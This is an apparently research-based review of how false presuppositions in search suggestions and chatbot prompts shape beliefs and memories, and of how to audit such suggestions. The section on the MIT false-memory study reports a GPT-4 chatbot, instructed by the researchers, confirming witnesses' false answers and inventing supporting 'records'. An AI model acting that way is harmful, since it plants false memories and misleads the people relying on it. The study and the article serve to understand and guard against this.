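Richard Harris produced a similar effect in 1973 with a presupposition. As Loftus recounts, he asked people to guess the height of a basketball player. The average guess was about 79 inches for "How tall was the basketball player?", which presupposes nothing about his height, and 69 inches for "How short was the basketball player?", which presupposes that he was short. People also guessed that a film lasted 130 minutes when asked how long it was, and 100 minutes when asked how short it was.

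Search suggestions often take the form "How bad is X?" For example, "How bad is metformin for your kidneys?" presupposes that metformin harms them, while "How does metformin affect your kidneys?" leaves that open. An auditor who looks only for "why" and "the" would miss the presupposition in the first question.

People will also answer questions about things that don't exist, including laws that pollsters have made up. Survey designers try to avoid such answers by offering "don't know" or by asking a filter question first. For example, "Have you ever smoked?" should come before "When did you stop smoking?" because the second question makes sense only to former smokers. A list of suggested queries has no such order, so a reader may see the second question without the first.

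### Presupposing a falsehood or stating it

Loftus showed that a question with a false presupposition distorts memory more than a neutral question does. But neither she nor Dodd and Bradshaw included a group that read a plain false statement, such as "There was a barn." The common claim that presupposing a falsehood is more persuasive than asserting it therefore needs other evidence.

In an error known as the Moses illusion, many people who read "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's. In 1988, Serge Brédart and Karin Modolo tested whether the position of the wrong name matters. People missed the error about 9% of the time when the name was the point of the sentence, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the ark". The figure was 34% when the sentence presupposed that Moses took some animals, as in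 "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the ark".

This supports the idea that people scrutinize presupposed content less. But the people in such experiments know the story of Noah, and their task is to notice a mistake. Someone who doesn't know whether the US has banned metformin could read the question closely and still find nothing wrong with it.

Implied falsehoods may also be harder to correct than stated ones. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* describes three experiments that compared the two. Corrections reduced people's reliance on both kinds of misinformation, but worked much less well when the original report had only implied it, even when the correction came with an alternative explanation of the events. People were no more likely to disbelieve the correction after implied misinformation, so distrust doesn't explain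 the difference. Perhaps people feel less need to revise a conclusion they drew themselves.

These experiments tested implied claims, which readers have to work out, whereas a presupposition comes from the wording. Together with the headline studies, they suggest that indirect false claims may persuade fewer people at first than outright ones but be harder to undo. The difficulty of undoing them is the more awkward problem for an operator, because it makes a correct answer to a bad question a less effective remedy.

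### A chatbot questions witnesses

Loftus returned to the subject nearly fifty years later with a team at the MIT Media Lab. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), they showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and assigned 50 to each of four conditions. Three groups answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One mentioned the place "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The control group answered no questions before the memory test.

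One of the three groups answered the questions in an online form. Another typed replies to a supposed police chatbot that followed a fixed script. The third used a GPT-4 chatbot that asked the same questions but also commented on each reply. The researchers had instructed it to confirm both correct answers and false answers to the misleading questions, and often to add detail.

| Condition | False memories, same day | False memories, a week later |
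|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five misleading items, averaged over each group, not shares of people. The online form doubled the rate of false memories on the first day, which replicates Loftus's basic finding. The scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from the form, so putting the questions in a chat window had no clear effect by itself, but the rate rose further when the chatbot endorsed the mistakes.

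In one exchange, a participant correctly doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have" and that a tattoo might have been easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen one. A human interviewer who behaved like this would probably mislead people too, and the experiment had no human interviewer for comparison, so it is better evidence about false confirmation than about language models in particular.

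After a week, false memories in the control group had almost doubled, which reduced the gap between that group and the feedback chatbot group from about 26 percentage points to 16. Ordinary forgetting may explain the increase, but the first memory test may also have planted some false memories by asking everyone about the nonexistent details, much as Loftus's neutral questions may have done.

Chan and colleagues also report that people who used the feedback chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, with averages of 1.02 and 0.475 on a scale that runs to 3. But under their scoring rule any false memory counts for at least 1, so the control group's average must include zeros for people who had no false memories. Part of the difference in "confidence" is therefore a difference in how many people were misled.

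In a later experiment by the same group, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article and then discussed it with a chatbot, read a summary of it or did neither. Some of the chatbots and summaries included false points, and the rest did not. People who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories of the article.

The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With 36 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested memory only on the same day. Because it did not specifically use misleading questions, its results apply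 more to chatbot answers than to suggested queries.

Being interviewed by a language model doesn't necessarily damage memory. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* compared models with human interviewers after children had watched a mock event. The children talked more and later recalled the event more accurately when a model wrote the opening questions, which were meant to put them at ease. Both groups got the same questions about the event itself.

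### From the witness to the search box

Loftus's 17% is not a reliable estimate of how many people will believe a false suggestion, because her students had watched a video and could compare the question with what they remembered. A patient who reads "Why is metformin banned in the US?" usually has no memory to compare it with. In this respect she is more like Swann's listeners, who had to form an impression of a stranger from the questions alone. She could therefore be easier to mislead than Loftus's students, but unlike them she can look the matter up.

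The lack of an interviewer could strengthen or weaken the effect. Dodd and Bradshaw's students were misled when the questions had no named source, as in autocomplete, but Swann's listeners ignored questions they believed were drawn at random. The effect may therefore depend largely on how users think suggestions are produced. They have much more reason to believe a premise if they assume Google knows why people are asking than if they think a program has strung likely words together. Google's notice that predictions aren't assertions of fact might lead users to discount the premise, but only if they have read it before they see the suggestion.

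Earlier memory research, as summarized in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, found that general warnings reduce misinformation effects but rarely eliminate them. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, warning people that reports can contain mistakes and telling them to rely on what they remembered helped them reject false details in a recognition test. Advice to rely on memory is of little use to a patient who has never known whether her drug is legal.

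Users also don't have to answer a suggested query. Loftus's students had to think about the barn, at least briefly, to estimate the car's speed, while someone typing in a search field may barely glance at the list of suggestions. That probably weakens the effect of seeing a suggestion once. But it also removes a safeguard, because people who have to answer a question have a chance to notice that it makes no sense.

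If the user clicks the suggestion, it works more like a headline above the answer. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* cites evidence that a misleading headline can have lingering effects even when the article corrects the mistake.

A search engine can display the same suggested query, with the same false presupposition, every time a patient looks up her medicine, whereas Loftus put each false presupposition to her students only once. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2017) warn in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade* that repeating a myth can reinforce it, even in an article meant to debunk it.

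Suggested questions can also appear to come from many people. Schwarz and colleagues list acceptance by others among the five things people consider when they judge whether a claim is true. The label "People also ask" suggests that others accept what the question presupposes, whereas a witness answering a questionnaire about the barn had no reason to think that anyone else remembered it.

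## What search and AI suggestions do to users' beliefs

The suggested query "Why is metformin banned in the US?" could lead a patient to believe the drug is banned in three ways. She may only read the suggestion, in which case the claim inside it is all that can mislead her. If she clicks it, the search engine looks for pages about a ban, and those pages can mislead her too. She may also reuse its wording later in her own question, such as "what can I take now that metformin is banned", so the suggestion can affect searches that the operator had no part in.

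Researchers have studied all three paths, mostly with suggestions that were slanted or negative, not false. The evidence is strongest for clicking.

### Reading a suggestion without accepting it

The best evidence on whether just reading suggestions affects beliefs comes from writing assistants, programs that offer to finish the user's sentences. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model set up to argue for one side. The model's opinion influenced both what people wrote, as judged by 500 independent raters, and the views they expressed in a survey afterwards.

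Some of those writers may have adopted an opinion because they had put it in their own post. A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, helps separate the effect of reading a suggestion from the effect of accepting it. The study had 2,582 participants, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*. They wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, and some received autocomplete suggestions that favored one side. The suggestions shifted attitudes by almost half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports.

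PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that about 30% of the people who saw biased suggestions accepted none of the suggested words, but their attitudes still shifted toward the suggested view. Because these people selected themselves by rejecting the suggestions, comparing them with a control group is less reliable than comparing whole groups. But many of them probably disagreed with the suggestions, which makes the shift more striking.

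The researchers told some participants beforehand that the AI would be biased and told others afterwards that it had been, but neither warning stopped attitudes from shifting. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views. General warnings had somewhat reduced the effect of misinformation in the memory experiments, but their failure here gives operators little reason to rely on a notice about how they generate suggestions.

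Writing an essay with an AI assistant is different from being offered a question, though. The writer has to produce an opinion on the spot, and the assistant repeatedly supplies the next words of her argument, with reasons, on a single subject. A suggested query is one line with no argument, and the person reading it usually wants to find something out, not defend a position.

The outcome is also different, because half a point on a scale measures a change of opinion about the death penalty, a question with no correct answer. Whether the US has banned metformin is a question of fact, and nobody can convert half a point into the share of patients who would come to believe in a ban. The effect on a patient could even be larger, because most people have thought about the death penalty before, but a new patient may know nothing about the legal status of her drug.

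PsyPost reports that the same arguments influenced people less when shown as a static list. Search autocomplete is somewhere between a static list and text that continues the user's words, since it changes with every letter but appears below what the user types. A People Also Ask box is closer to the static list.

### Which suggestions people click

In June 2016, a YouTube video accused Google of hiding negative suggestions about Hillary Clinton. For "hillary clinton is", Yahoo suggested "hillary clinton is a liar", while Google suggested "hillary clinton is winning". Google denied favoring any candidate. The psychologist Robert Epstein then began a series of five experiments on what he calls the search suggestion effect, the power of search suggestions to change opinions and votes. *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?* (Epstein, 2017) summarizes the first four, and *America's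 Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, includes a manuscript on all five.

The series began by showing 609 people lists of four search suggestions about the vice-presidential candidates Mike Pence and Tim Kaine. People could click a suggestion or type their own search. One version of each list contained a negative suggestion, such as "Mike Pence scandal", where the other had "Mike Pence office". The scandal suggestions got 41.6% of clicks, compared with 20% if people had chosen among the five options at random. They got 5.8 times as many clicks as the "office" suggestions, and 14.8 times as many among undecided voters.

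Those ratios depend heavily on how dull the alternative is. In a second experiment with 1,126 people, Epstein compared "scandal" with four different neutral suggestions. The advantage of "scandal" fell to 2.6 times, although its share of clicks was similar at 45%. People also preferred scandals about the other side. Liberals clicked "Pence scandal" 48.7% of the time and "Kaine scandal" 30%, while conservatives clicked "Pence scandal" 24% of the time and "Kaine scandal" 51%.

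A third experiment, with 542 people, was designed to isolate the effect of negative tone. It listed "suicide" with neutral and pleasant words that were about as common and as emotionally arousing. People had a 45% chance of clicking "suicide", compared with 10% for one of the other words. But each list had only one negative word, and "suicide" would stand out next to words like "fashion" and "holiday" whatever its tone. The participants also had no real reason to search, whereas someone who wants a politician's office address will presumably click "office".

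The fourth experiment varied the length of the list for 302 people. The chance of clicking the negative suggestion was 51% in lists of two, 39% in lists of four and 23% in lists of eight. Although people clicked the negative suggestion most often in lists of two, Epstein concludes that four is the best number for controlling people's searches, because longer lists make people less likely to type their own words. Google was displaying four at the time.

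Negative suggestions drew more than their share of clicks in all four experiments, which somewhat supports the suspicion that ranking by clicks favors alarming premises. But none of the suggestions was a question with a false presupposition, and none of the experiments measured belief.

### Suggestions and voting preferences

Epstein's fifth experiment did measure opinions. His team asked 340 Americans about the 2010 Australian election between Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard, excluding anyone more than slightly familiar with either candidate. The participants read a paragraph about each one and said which candidate they preferred. They then spent up to 15 minutes using an imitation of Google that contained 30 real search results, and stated their preference again.

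One group went straight to results that put pages favoring one candidate at the top. The other three groups first had to click one of four suggestions about a candidate. A positive suggestion led to results that favored that candidate, and a negative one led to the same results in reverse order.

| What participants saw | People | Change in number supporting the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable results, no suggestions | 83 | +39.6% |
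| Four positive suggestions | 91 | +48.9% |
| Three positive suggestions and one negative | 84 | −7.5% (not significant) |
| Four negative suggestions | 82 | −40.5% |

The main problem is that the experiment changed the suggestions and the results together. Everyone shown four positive suggestions got favorable results whichever one they clicked, and everyone shown four negative suggestions got unfavorable results. People who saw no suggestions shifted nearly as far as those who saw only positive ones, so the order of the results could account for most or all of the effect. Testing the suggestions themselves would require groups that saw different suggestions but the same results.

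In the mixed list, the single negative suggestion attracted 45.2% of the clicks. This sent almost half the group to results favoring the opponent, and the two shifts roughly canceled out. In this experiment, a suggestion mattered because it determined which pages people saw first.

Epstein's best-known claim is that suppressing negative suggestions for one side can turn a 50/50 split among undecided voters into more than 90/10. No group in the experiment came close to that. He reaches that figure by adding shifts of 39.6% and 48.9%, but the 39.6% comes from people who saw no suggestions. From an even split, a rise of 48.9% produces about 74/26. The closest comparison to one-sided suppression is between four positive suggestions for one candidate and a mixed list for the other. Adding those two shifts by Epstein's method gives about 78/22, and even that assumes both would occur in full in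 the same voter.

Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) had earlier described the same design with 661 people in *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*. Support rose by 37.1% without suggestions, 35.6% with four positive ones and 1.8% with the mixed list, and fell by 43.4% with four negative ones. They submitted that summary on September 19, 2017, the day data collection began according to the later manuscript, so these seem to be two separate runs. If so, the same laboratory found the pattern twice, but positive suggestions added nothing to the effect of favorable results in the larger run.

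Applying these findings to real elections requires further assumptions. Epstein estimates that biased suggestions, combined with biased results, might have shifted between 1.48 million and 2 million votes to Clinton in 2016. His participants knew little or nothing about the candidates, and he acknowledges that such people are usually easier to influence than better-informed undecided voters. American voters in 2016 had been hearing about Clinton for decades. The experiment also measured preferences right after the search, so its results don't show how long the shifts last.

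The narrower idea that slanted results change minds has better support. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, found similar shifts on a wide range of topics. However, this was again Epstein's own replication, and it concerned the ranking of results. Two marketing researchers who were not studying elections ran the most useful independent test.

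### Clicking a suggestion and searching in its terms

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 people. In the narrow search effect, people choose search terms that reflect what they already believe, and search engines return pages that match those terms so closely that people keep their beliefs after searching.

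To test the second part, the researchers chose the search terms themselves, so these studies are a fair approximation of clicking a suggestion. They randomly assigned 1,658 people to run one of two opposite Google searches, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups disagreed on all six topics. The gap ranged from 0.29 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary) for future crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. In the caffeine study, people who searched for health benefits rated caffeine's effects at 5.06 out of 7, those who searched for risks at 3.51, and those who searched for both at 4.43.

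Leung and Urminsky then ran the control that Epstein's experiment lacked. They gave 251 people different caffeine searches but secretly showed them all the same results, and found no difference in beliefs. So the search results changed people's minds in the main studies, and the wording of the search had no detectable effect by itself. With about 84 people per group, they could have missed a small effect. It is also well known that caffeine has health risks, whereas a false and surprising premise might mislead people before they see any results.

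The effect extended to behavior. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

Substituting search results without telling people also changed their beliefs. In one study, 674 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and typed their own search. Whatever they typed, the researchers' search engine returned results for either the benefits or the risks. Those who saw benefits rated the item 4.30 on average, and those who saw risks rated it 3.62. The paper reports an effect size of 1.97, but its test statistic implies about 0.35 standard deviations, which is small to moderate.

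People's own search terms were often slanted. When 768 people wrote search terms for the six topics, 9% to 34% of them leaned one way, depending on the topic. The direction correlated weakly with what people already believed (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was 0.34 when 713 others chose their own food or drink to search for, and only 8% of that group said they had searched to confirm a belief. People can therefore write biased searches without trying to confirm what they believe, and a suggestion can slant the search of someone who has no view on the topic.

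Leung and Urminsky asked 751 people for their views on caffeine, then let half of them search in their own words and had the rest search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Initial beliefs strongly predicted final beliefs in both groups, but the relationship was modestly stronger for people who used their own words (a coefficient of 0.64, compared with 0.55).

The problem persisted with chatbots. In a study with 774 people, those who read ChatGPT's answers to opposite queries differed by about half a standard deviation in their beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. This happened even though the answers acknowledged the other side. For example, the answer about caffeine's benefits also warned of insomnia and muscle tremors. The researchers used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so a current model might answer differently.

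### Broader results worked better than advice

Leung and Urminsky tested two ways of getting users to correct for a narrow search. Asking for a second search did not weaken the link between initial and final beliefs, although this study had only 130 people. In the other study, 431 people were assigned to search for caffeine's benefits or risks. Having some of them first consider how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs reduced the gap between the benefits and risks groups from 1.67 points to 0.87, which was still substantial.

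Changing the search results was more effective. When the search engine alternated results for the user's own search with results for a balanced one, 193 people viewed caffeine more favorably than with their own results alone (4.72 compared with 4.22). In a study of how age affects thinking, 770 people rated the effect at 3.88 after seeing balanced results and 3.28 after seeing results for their own search.

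A chatbot produced a similar difference among 793 people. The average was 3.98 when the chatbot was instructed to give several perspectives and 3.40 when it was instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer. In all these studies, users rated the broader material no less useful or relevant, which weakens the argument that users want only close matches.

These studies measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. Balanced results make sense for caffeine, which has both benefits and risks. But if half the results explained why the US banned metformin and half said there was no ban, a patient might conclude that the matter was in dispute. When a query contains a false presupposition, broader results are useful if they include a page that addresses the premise.

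### Carrying the wording into later questions

Users who doubt a suggestion may search online to check it. Kevin Aslett and colleagues found in five large studies that searching online to check a false news article could make people more likely to believe it. They suspected that people copied words from the article into the search field. Unreliable sites often share distinctive terms that better sources don't use, so such a search can lead people into a data void.

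In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Ateia and colleagues examined 765 searches from the one study that had recorded them. People who went on to identify the article as misleading made 411 of the searches, and people who went on to believe it made the other 354. The believers' searches shared more words with the headline, and the overlap stayed high as they continued. Those who identified the article as misleading started with less overlap, and their wording moved further from the headline with each search. They also searched more often (1.82 times on average, compared with 1.53) and got results from more reliable sources.

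This pattern doesn't prove that copying the headline caused the belief, since people who already trusted an article may have been more willing to use its words. To study the wording separately from belief, Elsweiler and colleagues had a language model write searches for 17 false articles, using the headline alone, the headline and first paragraph, or the full text. The quality of the sources Bing returned varied with the part of the article used, so wording affects what people find regardless of what they believe. Weak first searches improved when the model used the results page to rewrite them.

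In a final experiment with human users, tips in the interface had little effect. Reading the search listings in full seemed to help, probably because it gave people words that were not in the article.

A suggested query poses a similar danger. A patient who doubts that metformin is banned might search for "metformin ban reason", which assumes that it is. "Is metformin legal in the US" would be a better check, but to write it she would have to notice the presupposition and drop it.

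*The Power of Framing* (Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger, 2025) examines how readily people pick up wording they have just seen. The researchers asked 600 Americans to complete six rounds of news searches. In each round, participants typed a query, saw three headlines, chose one and then wrote another query. The researchers estimated that the previous query accounted for about 65% of the direction of the next one and the chosen headline for about 35%. The 35% figure probably overstates the headline's influence, because people chose headlines that interested them and may have searched for the same thing anyway.

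The randomized part of the experiment is better evidence. Five groups each saw mainly one type of headline, such as conflict, political strategy or single events, while a control group saw the ordinary top results. Headlines about single events led to more concrete queries than headlines about broad issues. After conflict headlines, people's next searches brought up more conflict headlines than the control group's did, by 8.9 percentage points, but that result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Conflict and strategy headlines also made the next query less similar to the headline people had chosen, whereas copying would have made it more similar.

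None of these effects built up over the six rounds, and the similarity to earlier headlines faded. This result is mildly reassuring about ordinary search, where each query starts fresh unless the user repeats an earlier one. It may not apply to chatbots, where a clicked follow-up prompt stays in the conversation.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned users to see model-written suggestions with false presuppositions and then measured their beliefs. Each study in the table differs from such an experiment in at least one important way.

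| Study | What people saw or used | Outcome | Effect | Distance from a false suggested question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Biased sentence completions | Attitudes to social issues | Almost half a point on a 1–5 scale | Opinions, not facts; people were writing, not searching |
| Epstein, first experiment | "Scandal" suggestions about politicians | Clicks | 41.6%, compared with 20% by chance | No false presupposition; no measure of belief |
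| Epstein, fifth experiment | Suggestions tied to slanted results | Voting preference | From +48.9% to −40.5% | Suggestions and results changed together |
| Leung and Urminsky, assigned searches | One of two opposite searches | Beliefs after using Google | 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations | Researchers required the search; most claims were debatable |
| Leung and Urminsky, identical results | Different searches, same results | Beliefs about caffeine | No detectable difference | Familiar premises that were broadly true |
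| Aslett and colleagues | A false article to check online | Belief in the article | Searching could increase belief | A whole article, not a single question |
| Poudel and colleagues | Headlines of one type | Wording of the next query | Small and short-lived | No false presupposition; no measure of belief |

*A Study on Understanding and Encouraging Alternative Information Search*, Pothirattanachaikul's doctoral thesis at Kyoto University, comes closest in setting. It placed a People Also Ask box above the results of searches about health remedies and tracked people's beliefs and search behavior. One experiment varied whether the first answer in the box agreed with what the user already believed. The other added a question about an alternative remedy and varied its place in the list. Neither experiment compared a question containing a false presupposition with a version without it.

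## Auditing suggestions for false presuppositions

An audit can measure how many suggestions contain a false presupposition without determining how many readers believe it. The auditor collects a sample of suggested queries, identifies what each one presupposes, checks whether that is true and calculates the share with false presuppositions. The best published example is Xiong and colleagues' study of People Also Ask (PAA), the source of the metformin question.

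### A model audit: 4,012 questions about medicines

The team, from Duke and Stanford, started with the 200 most commonly prescribed medicines in the United States, which gave 202 searches with generic and brand names included. For each search, a program opened a random question in the PAA box, then one of the new questions that loaded, and so on for up to ten questions. It did this twice per search and collected 4,012 questions.

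GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, then sorted the questions into three types. It put 646 (16.1%) in the group with false presuppositions. Another 302 (7.5%) were "dangerous", meaning they implied an unsafe action, as in "Can humans take trazodone for dogs?" The other 3,064 were benign. The paper's summary combines the first two groups to report that almost a quarter of the questions had a problem. Only the first group counts as false presuppositions, because the instructions to GPT-5 defined a dangerous question as one with no incorrect assumption.

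Questions with false presuppositions also tended to follow one another. After one such question, the next on the path had a false presupposition 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.9% after any other question. The odds of a false presupposition were between 1.4 and 3.4 times as high when every earlier question on the path had one as when none did.

This could mean that opening a false question leads Google to offer more of them. But some drugs probably attract more rumors than others, and every path for those drugs would contain many false questions, whichever questions the program opened. The comparison pooled all the drugs, so it can't separate the two explanations. Comparing paths within the same drug would help.

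A program that clicks at random ten times in a row also represents patients poorly, since they may never open the box. The paper doesn't give a separate rate for the questions shown when the page first loads, which are the ones most people see.

### Choosing the seed queries

A seed query is a search the auditor enters to bring up suggestions. A list of the 200 most prescribed drugs is a good source of seed queries because others can repeat the audit and nobody picked the drugs for being controversial. The usual mistake is to start from queries already known to produce bad suggestions. An auditor who types "why is metformin" will find false presuppositions quickly, but can't tell how common they are.

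Searches like that are still useful for finding cases to fix. Hazen and colleagues describe "red teams" that probe a search engine for bad suggestions, and templates such as "is [person] ..." that are often completed with derogatory endings. Auditors should report cases found this way separately from the rate.

Real search logs are another source of seeds. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) filtered a public collection of 10.4 million Bing searches down to questions about pregnancy and baby care, then added reworded versions of some, for a total of 1,508. The collection leaves out infrequent searches to protect privacy. Because those are the easiest to distort, an auditor who uses this log should add a separate group of obscure seeds, such as newly approved drugs.

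Autocomplete returns at most ten suggestions for a search term alone. In *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) collected many more by adding each letter from a to z after a politician's name, which can produce up to 270 suggestions. They then entered every suggestion as a new search, repeating the process to a depth of eight levels. They collected 21,407 suggestions for 55 German politicians in two days.

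This method collects irrelevant suggestions unless someone filters the results. One suggestion for the minister Volker Wissing was just "wissing", which is also the name of a town, so the researchers discarded every suggestion derived from it. They excluded the former minister Gerd Müller altogether because most of the suggestions were about the soccer player.

### Collecting over accounts, places and days

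Most auditors use what *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) calls sock puppets, programs that imitate real users. These programs let the auditor change one thing, such as the location, and hold the rest constant.

Hu and colleagues searched from a New York internet address on April 8 and 9, 2025, without logging in to Google. They repeated the collection from five locations and found no significant differences in the answers. Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, got identical suggestions from Baidu in China, Italy and Singapore. These checks suggest that location has little effect, but they don't show how a user's search history would change the results. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of breast cancer misinformation in TikTok search, collected its 9,020 results across 30 accounts.

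Auditors often search once, from one browser, and mistakenly report the result as what Google suggests. Suggestions change with the news, so the collection should cover several weeks and include some days without major news. If the same suggestion appears on ten days, the auditor should count it once and record how long it lasted.

The record for each suggestion should include a screenshot, the exact letters typed, the suggestion's position in the list, the time, the place and the account used. For People Also Ask (PAA) questions, it should also list the questions opened beforehand, and for follow-up prompts, it should include the whole conversation. Xiong and colleagues don't report the dates, location or account settings of their searches, so if a later audit finds a different rate, nobody will know whether Google or the method changed.

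Screenshots matter because a page's code can contain text that the user never sees. Hu and colleagues found 157 AI Overviews, Google's model-written summaries, that Google had generated and then hidden. An audit can also leave out text that users would see. Xiong and colleagues' total is close to one question per click, so it appears to omit the other questions that loaded at each step.

With follow-up prompts, the auditor should run each conversation several times, since a model may write different questions each time.

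### Extracting the presuppositions

The next step is to write out what each question takes for granted. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) describes a common automated method in which a language model lists a question's presuppositions, then checks each one. In one version, the model first turns the question into a statement, which makes the presuppositions easier to see. For example, "Why don't doctors prescribe lorazepam?" becomes "Doctors don't prescribe lorazepam for some reason."

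Some questions have several presuppositions. "What is the new painkiller with no risk of addiction?", another from the PAA audit, presupposes that a new painkiller exists and that nobody can become addicted to it. An auditor who checks only whether the painkiller exists would miss the second presupposition, which is the dangerous one.

Auditors can also easily extract a stronger claim than readers would take from the question. The lorazepam question could mean that no doctor prescribes the drug, which is false, or that many doctors avoid it, which is at least arguable. Auditors should record which reading they checked.

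Xiong and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to favor strong readings. They told it that any superlative assumes a single best or worst option, so "What is the best medication for anxiety?" and "Which fruit has the highest B12?" count as false along with the metformin ban. "What do cardiologists eat for breakfast?" is also on their list. These labels are logically defensible, since "the" does presuppose that there is only one. But wrongly believing that one fruit has the most vitamin B12 is much less dangerous than stopping a diabetes drug. The paper doesn't report the number of superlatives, so readers can't subtract them from the total.

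The instructions also give "Why is gabapentin bad?" as an example of a question with an incorrect assumption and "What is bad about clonazepam?" as an example of a well-formed one, though the two questions presuppose nearly the same thing about different drugs.

### Checking them against dated sources

GPT-5 labeled the questions without any reference material, but an auditor needs a source for each verdict, with its date and the country it applies to. "Why can't athletes take finasteride?" is on Xiong and colleagues' list of questions with false presuppositions, but the World Anti-Doping Agency did ban finasteride until the end of 2008. A rumor may also be based on a real event. In 2020, several companies recalled batches of extended-release metformin in the US because of an impurity, and a hurried checker could mistake an old headline about these recalls for evidence of a ban.

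Automated checkers reject true presuppositions more often than they accept false ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen tested several models on presuppositions already known to be true or false. On questions about cancer, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96 of 100 false presuppositions but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. It did better on simple facts, rejecting 281 of 300 false presuppositions and accepting 229 of 300 true ones. With extended reasoning turned on, the model performed the same on simple facts and accepted even fewer of the true presuppositions about cancer.

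Such a checker can do very well on a test made up mostly of false presuppositions and still produce mostly false alarms in an audit. If 13% of presuppositions were actually false, the checker would flag about a third of all presuppositions with the error rates for simple facts, and nearly three-quarters with the error rates for cancer.

According to the researchers, the models tend to reject presuppositions they can't verify. An auditor can limit this by allowing a third verdict, "unsupported", for presuppositions that no source confirms or contradicts. A person should review these before they count toward the rate of false presuppositions.

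### Labels that reasonable people dispute

The PAA audit includes "Can I take 2 ibuprofen 400 mg at once?" among its problem questions, on the grounds that the usual single dose without a prescription is 200 to 400 mg, so taking 800 mg on one's own initiative is risky. Xiong and colleagues therefore criticized two models for replying that 800 mg is generally acceptable. But doctors prescribe 800 mg as a single dose, and the paper cites no outside source for the limit. The right label depends on whether the auditor applies the nonprescription limit or the range a doctor may prescribe. Either way, the question is neutral and has no false presupposition.

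To select clearer cases for testing chatbots, the researchers had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, label the questions with the same instructions. The subset on which both models agreed included only 359 of the 646 questions with false presuppositions (56%), or 8.9% of all the questions collected.

The 8.9% figure is not a reliable estimate of the true rate, or even a reliable minimum, because the smaller model may have missed real cases, and two models from one company with identical instructions can make the same mistakes. The paper also doesn't report how many questions GPT-5-mini flagged that GPT-5 had passed. Still, the second model rejected the label 44% of the time, so the label is a weak basis for a precise percentage.

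Human labels are the better test, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 75% of a validation set of about 60 questions. The sample is small, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 84%. The questions were split roughly evenly among the three types, so random guessing would have matched about a third of the labels.

Auditors often use Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between coders while correcting for chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Hu and colleagues' human coders reached 0.98 on whether an answer was relevant but 0.74 on whether two answers contradicted each other. For presuppositions, at least two people should label the same random sample separately and calculate their agreement before discussing differences. If they agree only after discussion, the written rules need more work.

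### What other labeling schemes would miss

Some operators already have categories for bad suggestions and may want to reuse them. In *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) had crowd workers judge suggestions in a series of experiments, varying what the user had typed, what the user was looking for and which other suggestions appeared. They distinguish suggestions that are problematic on their own from those that are problematic only in combination with what the user typed. Hazen and colleagues, who include all three of these researchers, build on this work and describe suggestions along four dimensions.

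| Dimension | What it records | "Why is metformin banned in the US?" |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Harmful speech, illicit activity, misinformation or manipulation, stereotypes, adult content, other | Misinformation |
| Target | The person, group, business, disease or activity mentioned | A drug |
| Structure | Statement, question or loose words; length; how specific it is | A specific question |
| Harm | Offense, defamation, false beliefs, dangerous behavior and so on | A patient may stop taking her medicine |

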